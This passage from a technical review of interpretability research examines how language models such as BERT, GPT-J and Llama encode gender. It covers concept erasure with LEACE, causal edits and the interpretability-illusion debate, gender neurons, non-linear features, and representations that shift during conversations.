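He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when a two-valued task label, such as occupation here, is associated with the attribute. If women and men had the same average within each occupation, say n for nurses and e for engineers, then equal overall averages would require 0.8n + 0.2e = 0.2n + 0.8e, which holds only if n = e. The number would then no longer distinguish nurses from engineers. Deletion must therefore either leave linear gender information within occupations or remove the linear information about occupation. He and colleagues tested vectors from four image models, rather than language models,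 using 85 pairs of face attributes. Attributes remained readable within groups after LEACE for all four.

This probably explains an odd result in the experiment by Belrose and colleagues on BERT, a 2018 transformer. They deleted gender from its vectors for short biographies, then used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. To measure bias, they compared how often the classifier was right for women and for men in the same profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. When they retrained the profession classifier on the changed vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. The average vectors for women and men overall were still equal, but the new classifier could use differences between women and men within professions. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2020, and in their experiments on biographies they trained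 each round's gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

### Does the model need what was deleted?

The fall in the gap shows that the original profession classifier had used linear information about gender. But the researchers had trained that classifier as a separate tool. To test whether a language model's own later layers depend on this information, researchers have to delete it inside the model and then run those layers.

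Belrose and colleagues deleted linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They applied LEACE to the input of every layer in turn, recomputing the states after each deletion, because later layers could otherwise restore the information. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction error rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.66. This is strong evidence that the model relies on linear information about parts of speech, or at least on whatever LEACE removes along with it. A cruder deletion method raised the error to 3.26 bits, so the measured importance of an attribute depends a lot on how much other information the method damages.

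Belrose and colleagues also deleted the linear component for parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. The effect was small up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. So the layer where a probe works best is a poor guide to where the model depends on the information. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower attributes. Gender would be a natural choice. If GPT-J could still complete "By gender, a typical nurse is a" in the usual way after the linear component for gender was deleted, its answer would not depend on that component.

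### How to read the causality scores

The edits by Hernandez and colleagues test whether changing the component is enough to change the model's answer, whereas deletion tests whether the model needs the component. The right standard for judging the edits' success rate is the rate achieved by replacing the subject's whole state with another subject's, rather than 100 percent, because that replacement transfers everything the state contains, linear or not.

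For a one-token first name, replacing the whole state amounts to typing another name, so it should succeed practically every time. The edit changed the state along only 17 of 4,096 directions and succeeded 94 percent of the time. Changing a small linear part of the state can therefore reproduce nearly all of the effect of typing a different name.

Hernandez and colleagues did not report edits of the same size in random directions, the control that Marin-Llobet and colleagues used. That control would be useful here because the answer can change in only one way.

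A successful edit along a direction can also be misleading evidence that the model normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such an edit can change the output by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. For example, a model's internal state might consist of three numbers. The first differs between women and men, but later layers don't use it. The second is always zero, but later layers would respond if it changed. The third carries the gender information that the model uses. The model answers "woman" if the sum of the second and third numbers is positive.

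| State | First | Second | Third | Second + third | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | man |
| A woman | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | woman |
| The man, after the edit | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | woman |

The edit replaces the man's value along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the woman's and leaves the rest of his state unchanged. This reverses the answer, and position along (1, 1, 0) also distinguishes women from men, so the direction passes both of the usual tests. But the model never uses this direction: the groups' positions along it differ because of the first number, while the edit reverses the answer by changing the second, which never varies in ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues found cases of this kind in GPT-2 Small.

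Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, since reasonable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also attributed the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is partly about what to call an illusion. If a model spreads an attribute over many numbers, a useful direction will often include some that have no effect on the next layer. But the reply doesn't solve the practical problem that a successful edit alone can't show which mechanism the model normally uses.

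A linear map computed from derivatives avoids only part of this problem. It gives no weight to the first number, because later layers don't respond to it. In the example, the derivatives of the sum are (0, 1, 1), and the smallest edit that raises the sum by 1 is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Half of this edit's effect still comes through the dormant second number. The edits by Hernandez and colleagues might likewise work partly through pathways that GPT-J doesn't normally use, especially because the edits were 2.25 times as large as the map implied.

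A relation that scores high on both faithfulness and causality is better evidence of the model's normal mechanism than one that scores high on causality alone. Suppose the third number were also zero for everyone because gender reached the answer by some other route. The edit would still work, but the map would give the same answer for every subject, so it would be no more faithful than a constant guess. By this standard, occupations are the strongest of the gender relations, though the test included only about ten occupations.

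### Two studies in which gender was readable but had little effect

The Dutch BERT study and the study of wording in chat messages give some evidence that a model can encode gender without using it, but that evidence is weaker than it appears.

In the Dutch study, Klein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on gendered words, and it was about 92 percent accurate. The table shows how often it assigned the occupation word the same gender as the subject in 5,148 short sentences.

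| Subject and form of the occupation | Fits the stereotype | Contradicts the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 82.5% | 43.7% |
| Man | 93% | 40% |
| Woman, generic job title | 60% | 9% |
| Woman, title with a feminine suffix | 97% | 83% |

In sentences such as "The woman is a director", the generic word for "director" almost never fell on the female side. Adding a feminine suffix reliably moved it there, so the form of the word had far more influence than the subject of the sentence.

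However, Klein and colleagues measured only hidden states. They did not test whether BERT would write "she" or "he", and they say their conclusions are limited to representations. The study shows only that the subject's gender has little effect on one position along one direction.

The 9 percent may also exaggerate the effect. Klein and colleagues appear to have classified occupations by the sign of w · h, without the classifier's learned constant. If generic job titles tend to lie on the positive, male side, a female subject could move them all towards the female side and still leave most above zero. The LRE has the same problem when β misplaces its cut-off. Comparing each occupation's position after "the woman" with its position after "the man" would show how much the subject matters, whatever the cut-off.

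*It's How You Ask* comes closer to testing whether the linear component is used, because it measured the model's output. The researchers added "Sign off as" and a common first name to 1,034 requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. The gender associated with the name had no significant effect on the length, complexity or readability of the reply, but the wording of the request did. Requests with features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", received simpler and less formal replies. A linear probe could identify the gender of the name with 72 percent accuracy, and *It's How You Ask* concludes that the network encodes the name's gender but that this encoding doesn't influence the text.

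However, the probe and the replies seem to come from different models. The researchers probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while a footnote attributes all results to GPT-4 unless otherwise stated, and the description of the name experiment doesn't mention another model. Together, the probe and the replies therefore can't show that either model encodes gender without using it. The output measures were also poorly suited to detecting whether a model uses gender. A model might use the gender of a name to choose between "he" and "she" in a letter of recommendation without using it to set the length of an email.

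The researchers did not edit the states along the direction for the name's gender either. They edited them only for wording. Adding the wording probe's direction at layer 5 made the replies more hesitant, but the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of strengths. A better test would use one model throughout, edit the name's gender in its states, and measure outputs that should depend on that gender.

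### Gender neurons

Some researchers look for gender in individual neurons instead of directions. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers in a layer's feed-forward network. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) searches Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for neurons that respond to feminine, masculine or gender-neutral sentences. It compares each neuron's average activation, and how often the neuron is active, between one kind of sentence and the other two. It keeps a neuron only if the neuron responds clearly more to one kind.

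You et al. then asked the model to rewrite sentences in a given form, for example with "they" instead of "she", while they switched off the neurons for the other two forms. If they had selected the right neurons, words of the requested form should become no less frequent, and words of the other two forms should become rarer. They report that their method controlled gender more precisely than two earlier ways of selecting neurons.

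On the larger of the two datasets, the gender neurons were heavily concentrated in the first one to three layers, with a small rise near the end. This fits the finding that the gender maps in GPT-J worked best at early layers. But every sentence in that dataset contained a gendered or neutral term and a matching pronoun, so many of the neurons may only detect words such as "she", and the experiment doesn't show that the same neurons link "plumber" with men.

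Explanations based on neurons and on directions can also be compatible. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by the neuron's activation. If several gender neurons add similar vectors, together they produce a gender direction in the hidden state. The model would then use the neurons to compute gender and the direction to store the result. The disagreement is over whether a few neurons are enough. On a related question, Klein and colleagues found that all 768 numbers in a hidden state together classified gender with 92 percent accuracy. The single most informative number reached 77 percent, but leaving it out hardly lowered the accuracy of the full set.

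### Features with more than one dimension

Researchers can hardly detect more than one dimension with a two-valued label, because two group averages, such as those for women and men, always lie on a line. With three groups, the averages can form a triangle. For the labels "female", "male" and "neutral", LEACE may have to delete two directions, and in the GloVe experiment it left 298 of 300 dimensions. Neutral words need not lie halfway between female and male words. In the Dutch model, many single numbers worked well for identifying male words, but few did for female words, so Klein and colleagues doubted that male and female are opposite ends of one scale.

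*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found clear cases of features that need two dimensions, such as the circles that represent weekdays and months. Changing a hidden state's position on the weekday circle changed the model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so the model uses the circle. This counts against the claim that every attribute has its own direction, but not against linear maps, since an LRE can use dozens of directions.

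### Directions that change during a conversation

Nearly all of the experiments on gender used single sentences or short prompts. Lampinen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations in Language Models Can Change Dramatically over a Conversation*, studied directions that separate true from false answers and found that a direction fitted at one point in a conversation may not have the same meaning later. Answers about the topic under discussion could switch between the true and false sides, while unrelated general facts mostly stayed in place. Adding the same vector could also have different effects at different points.

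They did not study gender, which may be more stable than the truth of a disputed statement. But a conversation can introduce a nurse called Andrea and only later mention that he is a man. If the position of "Andrea" along the gender direction then changes, the model is updating its representation of the person. If the direction itself changes, a probe or a deletion fitted to single sentences could fail unnoticed. To distinguish these possibilities, one could fit a new probe at each stage of many such conversations and test it on all the other stages.
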